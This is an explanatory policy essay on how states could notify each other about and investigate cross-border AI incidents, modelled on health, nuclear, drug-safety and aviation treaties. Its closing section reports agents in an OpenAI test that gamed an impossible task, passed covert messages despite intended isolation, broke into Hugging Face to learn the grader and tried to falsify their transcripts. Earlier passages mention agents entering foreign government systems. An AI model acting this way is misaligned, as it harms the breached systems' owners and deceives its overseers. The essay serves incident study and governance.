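Chinese law generally puts the home government first. Since September 2021, makers of network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid people who find a vulnerability from sharing unpublished details with anyone abroad except the product's maker. After a researcher at Alibaba's cloud company reported the Log4j flaw to the American foundation that maintains the tool, the ministry suspended its information-sharing partnership with the company for six months because the company had not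 told the ministry promptly. If a Chinese developer's agent got into a ministry's server in another country through an unknown software flaw, the developer could probably warn the software's maker, but telling that country's response team about the flaw might break Chinese law.

### Two treaties that make states warn each other

States have accepted a duty to warn each other about other kinds of danger. Under the World Health Organization's International Health Regulations, a government must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event on its territory as a possible international emergency. Officials use a short decision form. A few diseases, such as smallpox, always require a notice. For other events they answer four questions:

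1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify the WHO of a health event if the answer to at least two of four assessment questions is yes. Every state names a contact point that the WHO can reach at any hour. The WHO can also act on reports from other sources and ask the government to confirm them, normally within 24 hours. It then passes on what other states need to know.

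Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, in response to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor had exploded on 26 April, but the Soviet Union announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Under the convention, a state must notify "forthwith" the countries that "are or may be physically affected", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then whatever it knows about the cause and likely spread, and send updates as it learns more.

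The nuclear convention fits AI incidents better in one respect, because the duty to notify falls on the state where the danger starts and covers accidents at private companies under its jurisdiction. A similar rule for AI would have required the United States to tell Australia about the Medicare access. The duty also applies before any harm occurs, when a release across a border is possible. The health regulations have a better test for which events to report. Officials could apply its four questions to an AI incident with little rewriting, while the nuclear convention leaves states to judge what is of "radiological safety significance" to a neighbour.

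Both treaties assume that the government knows about the incident. A nuclear operator works under a licence and must tell its regulator about an accident, whereas OpenAI had no clear legal duty to tell the US government about the Medicare access. A treaty on AI incidents would therefore need domestic reporting rules to support it. California has such a rule, but it sends reports to a state office that has no foreign counterpart.

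Neither treaty guarantees that states will be candid. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected the radioactive isotope ruthenium-106. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied being the source, and no state gave notice of an accident. Neighbouring countries could at least tell from their instruments that something had happened. When an AI agent reads files on a server, the only trace in the affected country may be an access log entry that looks like any other visitor's.

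### An early partial notice or a late complete one

OpenAI says it held back its notice to Australia because it wanted to give a full account. This reason has some merit, because an agency that acts on an incomplete analysis may shut down a service unnecessarily, or wrongly reassure the public and have to retract. A first search can also miss incidents. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. To disclose them quickly, it had relied on an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). The search missed some transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, while collecting material for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts,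 had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious.

The mistake seems to have done little harm. If Anthropic had waited for the larger search before publishing anything, the public would have learned of the three incidents about six weeks later, and the owner of the fourth system would have heard no sooner. OpenAI waited four weeks, and its email was still unreliable on credentials. Waiting allows a complete account only if the developer uses the time well, and the recipient cannot tell whether it did.

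Other reasons for waiting are reasons not to publish, and they don't rule out telling the affected organisations privately. Anthropic left those organisations unnamed in its October report because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, and because they had asked not to be named. The week of the cryptography announcements suggests that partial public warnings can do damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that conflicting warnings rattled markets. A private notice to a server's owner carries much less of that risk.

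Investigators of ordinary hacks sometimes keep quiet for a while so as not to alert the intruder. A developer whose own agent was the intruder doesn't have this reason to wait, since it can stop the agent first.

Warnings place a burden on the recipient. Services Australia spent two working days confirming a weakness, and an agency that received many vague notices would begin to ignore them. Still, two days of checking is much better than four weeks with credentials that someone else has retrieved. The 24-hour and 72-hour steps in NIS2 suit this situation well because an organisation can comply by sending a brief first message and correcting it later.

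### Legal protection for companies that disclose

A company's lawyers may also advise it to wait because a notice can be used as evidence against it. Australia's *Cyber Security Act 2024* addresses this problem for ordinary cyber incidents. An organisation that suffers an incident can volunteer information to the National Cyber Security Coordinator. Under the Act's "limited use" rule, officials may use that information only for permitted purposes, such as responding to the incident, advising ministers or reducing risks to critical infrastructure. They may not use it to pursue the organisation for breaking civil or regulatory law, and courts generally cannot admit it as evidence against the organisation.

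The rule does not give companies immunity. The permitted purposes include the work of enforcement bodies such as the federal police, so investigators can read the information and follow it up in a criminal case. If they obtain the same facts another way, they can use them in court. For example, if a company volunteers a summary of its agent's logs, investigators can still seek the logs themselves.

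Federal officials may pass the information to a state government body only if a minister of that state has agreed in writing that the scheme applies to that body. This matters because two of the systems that OpenAI's agents accessed belonged to New South Wales and Victoria.

OpenAI probably could not have relied on the rule when it wrote to Services Australia. Its location was no obstacle, since the Act applies outside Australia. But the Act aims to encourage organisations "impacted, or probably impacted" by an incident to come forward, and the organisation impacted was Services Australia. OpenAI also wrote to the agency's mailbox, not to the Coordinator.

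Extending similar protection to developers, as the rapid review suggests, would therefore be a bigger step than it looks. Protecting a victim's report does the public little harm, because courts seldom need to hold the victim responsible. But a developer may have caused the incident through carelessness, and the people harmed may need its admission to prove that. Legislators could reduce this conflict by protecting only the notice, and only if the developer sends it within a fixed number of hours, while leaving the underlying records open to regulators and courts. The deadline would give developers a reason to report early.

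The Australian protection also applies only in Australian courts. A company that sent the Australian government a frank notice would still have to consider how a California court would treat it, and California's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI by the end of September. NIS2 offers weaker protection, providing that notifying does not by itself increase the operator's liability, and it binds only EU states.

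### What to put in a first notice, and where to send it

The Medicare email described a "security vulnerability", and staff at Services Australia handled it as one. A developer can avoid that with one opening sentence: an AI system that we operate entered your system without permission. The rest of a usable first notice is short, and the developer can write most of it from its own logs within a day:

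- the addresses of the systems the agent reached, the times in UTC, and the network addresses it came from, so that the owner can find the visits in its own logs;
- what the agent read, copied, changed or left behind, as far as the developer knows;
- any passwords or keys it may have obtained, with advice to replace them now;
- whether the agent is still running, and what the developer did to stop it;
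- which other organisations and countries are affected, or at least how many;
- a reference number that the developer uses in every notice about the same behaviour;
- a named person with a telephone number, and the date of the next update.

The developer also has to say what it has not yet checked, because "we found no evidence that the model accessed credentials" can mean either that someone searched all the logs or that nobody has looked. Asking the owner to keep its access logs also helps, since many organisations delete them after a few weeks or months and investigators will want them later.

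The notice should go first to the system's owner, through its security contact if it has one, and on the same day to the affected country's national response team. In Australia that is the Signals Directorate's Cyber Security Centre. The team can reach ministry staff whom a foreign company cannot, and it can notice when several agencies have received similar warnings. If the developer cannot find a contact, FIRST, the international association of response teams, publishes a directory of its members, and the developer's own national team can usually make the introduction. The developer should then phone to check that someone has read the notice.

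The response team is a less suitable recipient when nobody has broken into a system, as with the false murder tip or the spam filter that blocks real messages. The notice then has to go to the body that deals with the harm, such as a police force or a telecoms regulator, with a copy to the country's AI safety institute if it has one. Agarwal and Nene recommend that a country without a general AI law choose one existing government body to collect reports of AI failures in its telecoms networks. A country could do the same for every sector by publishing a single address for AI incidents, with staff who check it at night and at weekends. It would not need a new law or any foreign government's agreement.

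## Noticing harm scattered over many countries, and how drug safety does it

A developer can warn people only about incidents it knows of, and some harm is hard to see from any one place. Suppose hospitals in twenty countries use the triage tool from the Lisbon example, and in each country it ranks one or two heart attacks a year as minor cases. Tired staff make the same mistake, so only someone who compared the cases across countries would suspect the tool.

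Medicines pose the same problem. A trial with 20,000 volunteers will probably miss a side effect that affects one person in 100,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of harm after they approve a drug, a practice called pharmacovigilance. It became international after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in many countries around 1960. In 1968 the World Health Organization started a programme to pool national reports.

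### Who reports, and what a report contains

Doctors, pharmacists and patients can all report a suspicion that a medicine harmed someone, without having to prove the link. The EU's basic law on medicines, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), requires member states to encourage all three groups to report. For vaccines and other biological medicines, states must also try to identify the batch, because a fault may affect a single production run.

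Companies have stricter duties. *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, a US federal regulation published online in the eCFR, requires a company to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about every serious and unexpected reaction within 15 calendar days of first hearing of it, whether it happened in the United States or abroad. Serious reactions include death, a stay in hospital, lasting disability and birth defects. A reaction is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it. The company must then investigate and send any new information within another 15 days. If it fails to keep records and report, the FDA may withdraw the drug's approval. Filing a report is not an admission that the drug caused the reaction.

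A company must therefore write to its American regulator if even one patient in Portugal has a surprising reaction. California's SB 53 would not require a report if a chatbot or triage tool harmed one person through an ordinary mistake.

In the EU, a company that sells medicines must also name a qualified person who lives and works there and is responsible for its monitoring system. National authorities can ask for a local contact as well. The authorised representative under the AI Act doesn't have to run any monitoring.

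Reports from different countries are comparable because they use the same electronic format, called E2B, and the same dictionaries of reactions and drugs. A liver injury in Nairobi gets the same code as one in Oslo. American reports also give the lot number, the other medicines the patient took, whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped the drug, and whether it returned when the patient restarted. A reaction that stops and returns with the drug is strong evidence, even in one patient, that the drug caused it.

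National authorities send their reports to VigiBase, the WHO's database, which the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden maintains. *Global patterns and trends in spontaneous reporting systems* (Panajotovikj and Mestres, 2026) found that it held 42.4 million reports from more than 160 countries at the end of 2025, about three million of them duplicates. Of the reports not about COVID-19 vaccines, consumers had sent 41 percent and physicians 40 percent. Only 1.6 percent came from the WHO's African region, so the database is least likely to reveal a problem that occurs mainly there.

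### Working out a signal

A regulator with millions of reports needs a way to pick out the suspicious ones. One common method is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which compares how often a reaction appears in the reports on one drug with how often it appears in the reports on all others. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 reports on a drug mention liver failure, against 100 of the 50,000 reports on other drugs:

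PRR = (20 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (100 ÷ 50,000) = 2% ÷ 0.2% = 10

The share of reports that mention liver failure is ten times as high for this drug as for the others. A small number of reports can produce a high ratio by chance, so analysts also calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio, which here runs from about 6 to 16. Panajotovikj and Mestres count a result as a signal if the lower end is above 1 and at least five reports support it, and this result easily meets both conditions.

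Pooling reports across countries matters because a signal requires at least five cases. If the same reports were split equally among ten countries, each would have two cases of liver failure among 100 reports on the drug, and ten among 5,000 on other drugs. Every country's ratio would be 10, but none would have enough cases to count as a signal.

The ratio does not measure how many patients the drug harms, since twenty reports could come from ten thousand users or from ten million. It also depends on what else people report. If a further 1,000 reports arrive about nausea, the ratio for liver failure falls to 5, although the drug is no safer for the liver. Newspaper stories can raise the ratio by prompting patients to report. The disease being treated can also raise it, as a medicine for heart failure will attract reports of deaths because its users have heart failure. A high ratio is a reason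 to investigate, and regulators need other evidence to decide whether the drug caused the harm.

### The AstraZeneca vaccine, March and April 2021

Norway began using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in February 2021 and gave 132,488 first doses in five weeks, mostly to health workers under 65. *Vaccine Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia* describes five previously healthy health workers who then developed severe clots in the veins that drain the brain. They also had low levels of platelets, the blood cells that help blood to clot, which is unusual because a shortage of platelets normally causes bleeding.

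Denmark and Norway paused the vaccine on 11 March. The Danish Health Authority said it was responding to reports from Denmark and other European countries. By 16 March, 17 EU member states had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*.

The European Medicines Agency's safety committee published its first conclusions on 18 March, in *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). About 20 million people in Britain and the European Economic Area had received the vaccine. The committee had 469 reports of clots of all kinds, fewer than it would expect among that many unvaccinated people, so a search for "blood clots" would have found nothing wrong.

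The result was different for the rare clots in the brain's veins. The committee expected 1.35 cases among people under 50 within 14 days of vaccination, based on rates before the pandemic. Member states and Britain had reported 12, almost nine times as many. The committee warned that the expected figure was uncertain, partly because COVID-19 itself causes clots. It called a link possible but unproven, and said the vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks.

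This comparison of observed and expected cases is stronger evidence than a PRR, but it requires knowing how many people of each age were vaccinated and how often the illness normally occurs. European health services could supply both.

On 7 April the agency said the vaccine's product information should list the clots as a very rare side effect. According to the BBC's *Covid*, Britain's regulator had by then counted 79 cases and 19 deaths after 20 million doses, and the country began offering people under 30 a different vaccine. Most of the dates below come from *Planning and Organization of the COVID-19 Vaccination Campaign* (Cadeddu, Rosano and colleagues, 2022).

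| Country | Paused | Resumed | Age limit introduced in the following weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 11 March | Never | – |
| Norway | 11 March | Never | – |
| France | 15 March | 19 March | 55 and over |
| Germany | 15 March | 19 March | 60 and over |
| Italy | 15 March | 19 March | 60 and over |
| Spain | 15 March | 24 March | 60 and over |
| Sweden | 16 March | 25 March | 65 and over |
| Hungary | Did not pause | – | None reported |
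| Britain | Did not pause | – | 30 and over, where an alternative was available |

The countries shared their evidence but decided separately. Denmark, for example, accepted the agency's assessment but still dropped the vaccine. The Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Coronavirus Disease COVID-19* explains that the epidemic there was stable and most people at risk had already had a vaccine or an appointment for one. A rare but deadly side effect mattered more in those conditions than in a country with full hospitals.

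Later research supported the signal. *Analysis of Thromboembolic and Thrombocytopenic Events* compared each person's rate of illness after vaccination with the same person's rate at other times. The vaccine was associated with more clots in the brain's veins in Norway, Finland and Denmark.

Critics had warned that the pauses would frighten people away from vaccination. Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused with nine that didn't. First-dose uptake of all COVID-19 vaccines was 0.52 percent lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But people in the other nine countries saw the same headlines, so the pauses may have damaged confidence across Europe without this comparison detecting it.

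### Applying the method to AI

The method would work fairly well for the triage tool. Doctors and nurses see its mistakes, the Dublin firm can tell which version a hospital was running, and the logs record how many patients the tool ranked. Once Article 73 applies, the Commission could pool the reports that national authorities pass on to it. For a baseline error rate, it would also need to know how often nurses make the same mistake without the tool.

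Chatbot users are much harder to count. Registers record who received a vaccine, and a drug's sales give at least a rough count of its patients. Only the developer knows how many people in Portugal used a given chatbot last week, and for open-weight models nobody knows.

The product also changes while people are using it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) describes an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the new version behaved as OpenAI wanted in 92 percent of cases and the previous one in 27 percent. Both were called GPT-5, so a database that recorded only the name would have mixed two products that behaved very differently. OpenAI had also begun moving sensitive conversations to safer models, so a user might not be talking to the model they had selected. A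 report of harm would need the date and time of the conversation so that the developer could work out the version.

People who are already lonely or becoming delusional may turn to a chatbot because of it, much as people with heart failure take heart medicine. Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can tell, for a single conversation, whether the harm would have happened without the AI. Stopping and restarting a chatbot is also less informative than stopping and restarting a drug, since the model may have changed in between. Developers have one advantage over drug companies, because they often release an update to some users before others and could compare the two groups in the weeks between.

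The remaining problem is who would file the reports. Doctors send about two-fifths of the reports in VigiBase, but a psychiatrist who admits a patient with delusions has no form for reporting chatbot use and no authority to send it to. The patient may not believe anything is wrong, but consumers send as many reports on medicines as doctors do, which suggests that relatives and users would report chatbot harms if they had somewhere to do it. A health ministry could start by having emergency departments ask which chatbot a patient had been using, and when.

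### OpenAI's estimate of users at risk

Developers can also look for harm in their own records, without waiting for complaints. In an October 2025 post, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* applied these shares to roughly 800 million weekly users and got about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so these numbers cannot be added together.

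Gomez and colleagues estimate that around 500,000 users have risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This estimate is too low, because the 0.07 percent figure they rely on covers only psychosis and mania.

To make the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review its definitions, and measured how often such conversations occurred. OpenAI acknowledges that detecting something so rare produces many false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 500 of every million users are in a crisis. A detector that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 of the others will flag 400 people correctly and 300 by mistake, for a total of 700, or 0.07 percent of users. If an engineer then loosens the detector so that it wrongly flags six in 10,000, the total rises 43 percent, to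 1,000, even though no one's health has changed.

OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that later figures may not be comparable. The post gives no breakdown by country, so a ministry in Portugal could only apply the worldwide average. It also doesn't compare ChatGPT's users with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The figures show how many people in apparent distress are talking to ChatGPT, but not how many became ill because of it or how many it helped.

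### Reporting a change in the rate of harm

Gomez and colleagues call psychological harm from chatbots a standing condition, a low-level harm that continues across a large population without a clear beginning or end. If harm to half a million people a week counted as an incident, the developer would have to report the same incident every week, and officials would soon stop reading the reports. But if it didn't count, the law would not cover one of the largest risks of chatbots.

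Gomez and colleagues therefore propose reporting a change in the rate instead. Banks already do this with fraud. Some fraud happens every day, so they compare losses with a baseline and escalate when the losses exceed an agreed tolerance. For AI they suggest three steps:

1. **Agree on categories of harm.** OpenAI counts signs of psychosis and suicidal intent. Anthropic has studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", which overlaps with OpenAI's categories without matching them. Nobody can combine the two.
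2. **Measure continuously.** Both companies have published figures from a single study, not a regular series.
3. **Set the tolerance.** A developer would report a sudden rise above the baseline, a sustained increase over a fixed period, or the crossing of a set limit.

Suppose a country has two million weekly users and the detector normally flags 0.07 percent of them, or 1,400 people. Chance would seldom move that number by more than about 75, so a rise to 2,000 in the week after an update would stand out even in a small country. A false alarm would more likely come from a change in the detector. The developer could rule that out by running the old and new detectors on the same week's conversations, and an outside auditor could check the result.

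Under the proposal, a regulator that sets the baseline at today's rate accepts whatever harm the product is already doing and reacts only when things get worse. Better measurement wouldn't change this. Drug regulators avoid the problem by asking whether a medicine's benefits justify its known risks, even when the rate of side effects is steady. Deciding how much harm to tolerate from chatbots would need the same judgement, and countries would probably reach different answers, as they did with the vaccine. They could still use the same data, provided developers published national figures.

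Only the developer can produce those figures for a hosted model. Gomez and colleagues point out that without agreed categories and continuous monitoring, developers will in effect set their own baselines. They also expect that reliable baselines will require combining data from several developers. No AI law discussed here requires a developer to publish such a series.

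## Investigating abroad, and how aviation shares the work between states

When a report or a sudden rise in harm shows that something has gone wrong, an investigator has to find out why, often with the evidence in another country. Aviation has long faced the same problem. When an American-built airliner crashes in Africa, the wreckage, the airline's records and the designer's drawings may be in different countries, and each government has a reason to want control. Rules dating from 1951 set out each government's role.

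### How Annex 13 divides the work

The rules are in *Annex 13* to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, issues the annex. A member must follow the annex's standards or notify ICAO that it cannot.

The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, though it may delegate the work. It must protect the wreckage and alert the other countries concerned as fast as it can, even if its information is incomplete. Four states have a right to take part, and one country often fills more than one of these roles:

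- the state of registry, where the aircraft is registered;
- the state of the operator, where the airline has its main place of business;
- the state of design, which has jurisdiction over the company responsible for the design;
- the state of manufacture, which has jurisdiction over the company that assembled the aircraft.

Each of these countries may appoint an accredited representative, normally from its own accident investigation authority. Representatives may examine the wreckage, suggest questions for witnesses, see all relevant evidence, attend the readout of the flight recorders and join the discussion of causes. In return, they must share what they know and keep the findings confidential until the lead country agrees to release them. The manufacturer's engineers can help, but only as advisers to their government's representative. A country whose citizens died may send an expert with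 narrower rights.

The lead investigator must have "unhampered access" to the wreckage and recorders, and control over them. A state without a suitable laboratory should use another state's. The lead state must send a preliminary report to the other states and ICAO within 30 days of a crash involving all but the smallest aircraft, and publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If it misses that deadline, it must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the crash. The states taking part normally get 30 days to comment on the draft. The lead state must then either change the report or, if the commenting state wishes, attach the comments to it.

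The sole purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents. Courts and regulators deal with blame in separate proceedings. Investigators may give them cockpit voice recordings, witness statements or draft reports only if a designated authority first decides that disclosure matters more than the damage it could do to future investigations. Pilots will say less in an interview if they expect a prosecutor to read it.

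Aviation investigators also study events in which nobody was hurt. ICAO calls an event a "serious incident" if it had a high probability of becoming an accident but did not, which is almost the reverse of the term's meaning in the AI Act. The state of registry or the state of the operator must report such an event to the country where it happened if that country doesn't know about it. The Medicare access would have fitted that rule well.

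### The Boeing 737 MAX crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft were Boeing 737 MAX 8s. In each crash, a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a sensor gave it a false reading of the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air.

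Indonesia led the first investigation. Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB, appointed a representative and helped download and analyse both recorders, although Australia had neither built nor operated the aircraft. Searchers found the voice recorder on 14 January 2019, eleven weeks after the crash. Tempo's *KNKT* (2019) reported that Indonesia would not describe the recorder's contents publicly before the final report. Indonesia published that report on 25 October 2019, four days before the 12-month target.

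Ethiopia led the second investigation, while regulators around the world grounded the aircraft. Ethiopia sent the recorders to the BEA, the French accident investigator, to keep the analysis independent of the American manufacturer, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*. The BEA had returned the data by 18 March, eight days after the crash, according to its *Safety investigation into Boeing 737 MAX 8 accident* (2019).

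Agreeing on what the data meant took far longer. Ethiopia published its final report on 23 December 2022, almost four years after the crash, partly because of the pandemic and a civil war. The report named the nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. All ten contributing factors also concerned MCAS or Boeing, according to Fear of Landing's *Controversy Surrounds Final Report on Ethiopian flight 302*.

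The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American investigator, accepted that MCAS played a part but thought Ethiopia had given too little attention to crew training and emergency procedures. Ethiopia blamed the sensor problem on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The NTSB concluded that something, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane, and complained that Ethiopia had left out its evidence for this. The BEA stressed the minutes before MCAS first activated, saying that "the crew's inadequate actions" and poor teamwork in that period contributed to the accident, according to the flight-tracking service Flightradar24.

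Ethiopia had also handled the comments badly. Its report only linked to the American and French comments on an early draft, which it had since changed substantially. Jennifer Homendy, who chaired the NTSB, called the lack of a chance to review the final version "unprecedented", according to The Jakarta Post's *NTSB rebukes Ethiopia over Boeing 737 MAX report* (2023). Annex 13 provides no penalty for this. The NTSB (2022) instead took the "unusual step" of publishing its comments itself, and added a second set in January 2023.

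Ethiopia was in the wrong on procedure. Both governments had an interest in how the causes were explained, since Ethiopia owns the airline and Boeing is one of America's largest exporters. The French view of the crew is harder to dismiss, because Ethiopia itself had chosen the BEA for its independence. The annex did not produce agreement, but it gave three investigators the same evidence, so an outsider can compare their reasoning.

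Conflicts of interest have caused worse failures. In March 2026, ICAO acknowledged that some governments had ended investigations early or transferred them to other bodies, so final reports came late or never. It was responding to accidents linked to suspected deliberate interference with aircraft. New guidance suggests that a country with a conflict of interest delegate the investigation or invite observers, and the amended annex will make clearer that investigators must have unrestricted access to evidence. The changes apply from November 2028.

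### The same roles in an AI incident

Most of the aviation roles have a counterpart when an AI agent enters a foreign computer, but the duties attached to them do not.

| Aviation | Closest match for AI | Medicare case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the crash, which leads | Affected country | Australia | Any rule that gives it the lead |
| State of the operator | Country of the deployer | United States | A duty to supply information or send a representative |
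| State of design | Developer's country | United States | The same duty |
| State of manufacture | Perhaps the country where the developer trained the model | Probably the United States | Agreement on whether this role matters for software |
| State of registry | None; China and the EU register only some systems | None | A register that brings duties in a foreign investigation |
| Flight recorders | Agent transcripts and system logs | Held by OpenAI | A standard for what to record and how long to keep it |
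| Neutral laboratory | An AI safety institute or a nonprofit such as METR | None read the logs publicly | Equipment, staff and a right to the evidence |

Under rules like Annex 13, Australia would have led an investigation of the Medicare access and controlled the agent's logs. An American official would have taken part, with OpenAI's engineers as advisers, and OpenAI could have commented on the draft report. A preliminary report would have been due on 10 October, counting from the date of OpenAI's email. Australia instead held its rapid review, which examined the government's arrangements and not the agent.

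Giving the lead to the affected country works for a break-in that damages one system, but works badly for a chatbot that harms users in thirty countries, each with an equal claim to lead. When an accident happens outside any country's territory, such as in the open ocean, Annex 13 has the state of registry investigate. The nearest equivalent for AI would put the developer's country in charge. That country can obtain the records, but it would be investigating one of its own companies, which is the conflict of interest that worries ICAO. When the developer and the victim are both American, as in the Hugging Face break-in, the United States would fill every main role and no foreign government would automatically have the right to take part.

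Drones are a closer comparison for AI agents than airliners are, because a drone and its pilot can be in different countries. Since 26 November 2026, Annex 13 has covered drones that hold an airworthiness certificate or fly under an operator's authorisation. The lead investigator can examine the remote pilot station and its recordings as well as the aircraft. A similar rule for AI would let the lead investigator examine the developer's servers.

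AI would still lack an equivalent of aviation's recorder standard. International rules specify which aircraft must carry recorders, and manufacturers build them to survive a crash. The airline cannot decide afterwards which minutes to keep. An AI developer, by contrast, decides what its systems log, who may read the logs and when to delete them. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Those rules don't apply yet, and they don't cover a general-purpose model during testing.

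Australia also could not have sent the evidence to a laboratory, as Ethiopia did. An official can carry a flight recorder to Paris, but the weights of an unreleased model are among its developer's most valuable secrets, and running the model takes specialised computers. In practice, outside investigators have to go to the developer and work on its machines, under conditions it sets.

### What evidence an investigator needs, and how soon it disappears

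Investigators need technical records of what the system did and organisational records of how people supervised it. Sidhu and colleagues count users' interactions, agents' actions, and changes to tasks or permissions as technical records. The organisational records cover design changes after release, safeguards, accepted risks, and how staff approve or escalate decisions. Some of these records can disappear within minutes.

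| Evidence | What it can show | How soon it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of requests, actions, results and reasoning | What happened, and in what order | During the run, if the agent's environment resets; often after 30 days or less for a business customer's requests |
| Exact model version and settings | Which model to test | At the next update, unless the developer keeps a copy |
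| Tools and permissions | What the agent could reach | Within hours, because cutting off access is a sensible first response |
| Monitoring alerts | What the developer could have known, and when | At the end of the monitoring system's storage period, which the developer sets |
| Instructions, including messages from other agents | Whether anyone asked for the behaviour | Whenever someone edits them or clears temporary files |
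| Approvals and staff messages | Who accepted the risk | When accounts close or chat messages expire |
| Access logs of the affected system | Which visits came from the agent | After a few weeks or months |

OpenAI found the Medicare access because it had kept the records of its training runs. If a business customer had been running the agent instead, and the developer had deleted such records after 30 days, the transcript would have been deleted 53 days before Services Australia received its email.

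Keeping every record also has drawbacks. Sidhu and colleagues point out that logging user data raises privacy concerns, even when companies remove names. A deployer may never see the context a user gave the model, and current agents' memory systems may not be good enough for investigators to trace a decision. A preservation request should therefore specify the dates, accounts and types of record the developer must keep, and be sent on the day the affected country learns of the incident.

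Repairing a system can also destroy evidence. Under Article 73(6) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate and take corrective action after reporting a serious incident. It must tell the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The rule does not require their permission, so they have no automatic right to stop the change.

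In the Lisbon example, the Dublin firm would want to correct its triage tool at once, because the next patient may arrive that night. Article 73(6) would allow this once the firm had informed the regulator. The article restricts "any investigation" that alters the system, so a provider could argue that a pure repair isn't covered. That argument is weak, because the same paragraph treats corrective action as part of the investigation. The firm can preserve the evidence by copying the old version, with its settings and instructions, before installing the new one. Because software can be copied, unlike wreckage, an AI provider seldom has to choose between preserving evidence and protecting people.

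The rule, like the rest of Article 73, has no practical effect yet, and it would not have covered the models in either OpenAI break-in.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

The fullest outside investigation of an AI incident so far took place at OpenAI's invitation. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, 44 days after the last significant attack on Hugging Face.

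OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with METR, one of which OpenAI had added. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of the terms. METR kept the right to state whether it thought OpenAI had removed anything important, and it thought OpenAI had not, except at points marked in the text. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

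METR had already set out what it thinks an investigator needs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI provided some of it.

| What METR thinks investigators need | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the unreleased model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents |
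| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps, and no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| To search the training data for similar behaviour | Nothing; the origins of the behaviour in training were outside the scope |

METR at first had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Because METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a second, overlapping set of 1,196, which covered nearly all the agents that had used their main communication channel.

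The test, called ExploitGym, asked each agent to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Its creators estimated that 30 to 40 percent of the programs could not be broken into that way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another in the internal service that supplied software packages. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

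Wijk and colleagues found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated grader worked. Early accounts held that they wanted the answers to the test. The agents had worked out within hours how to calculate the flags, but they believed that the grader would read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the calculated flags would have passed.

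This matters for the part of California's law about models that deceive their developer. In every case METR saw where an agent explained why it wanted to falsify its transcript, it aimed to fool the grader, not a human. A company could argue that the law doesn't cover this, and a regulator could reply that the grader was the developer's own control. The legal question depends on facts that came to light only because OpenAI let outsiders read the agents' reasoning.

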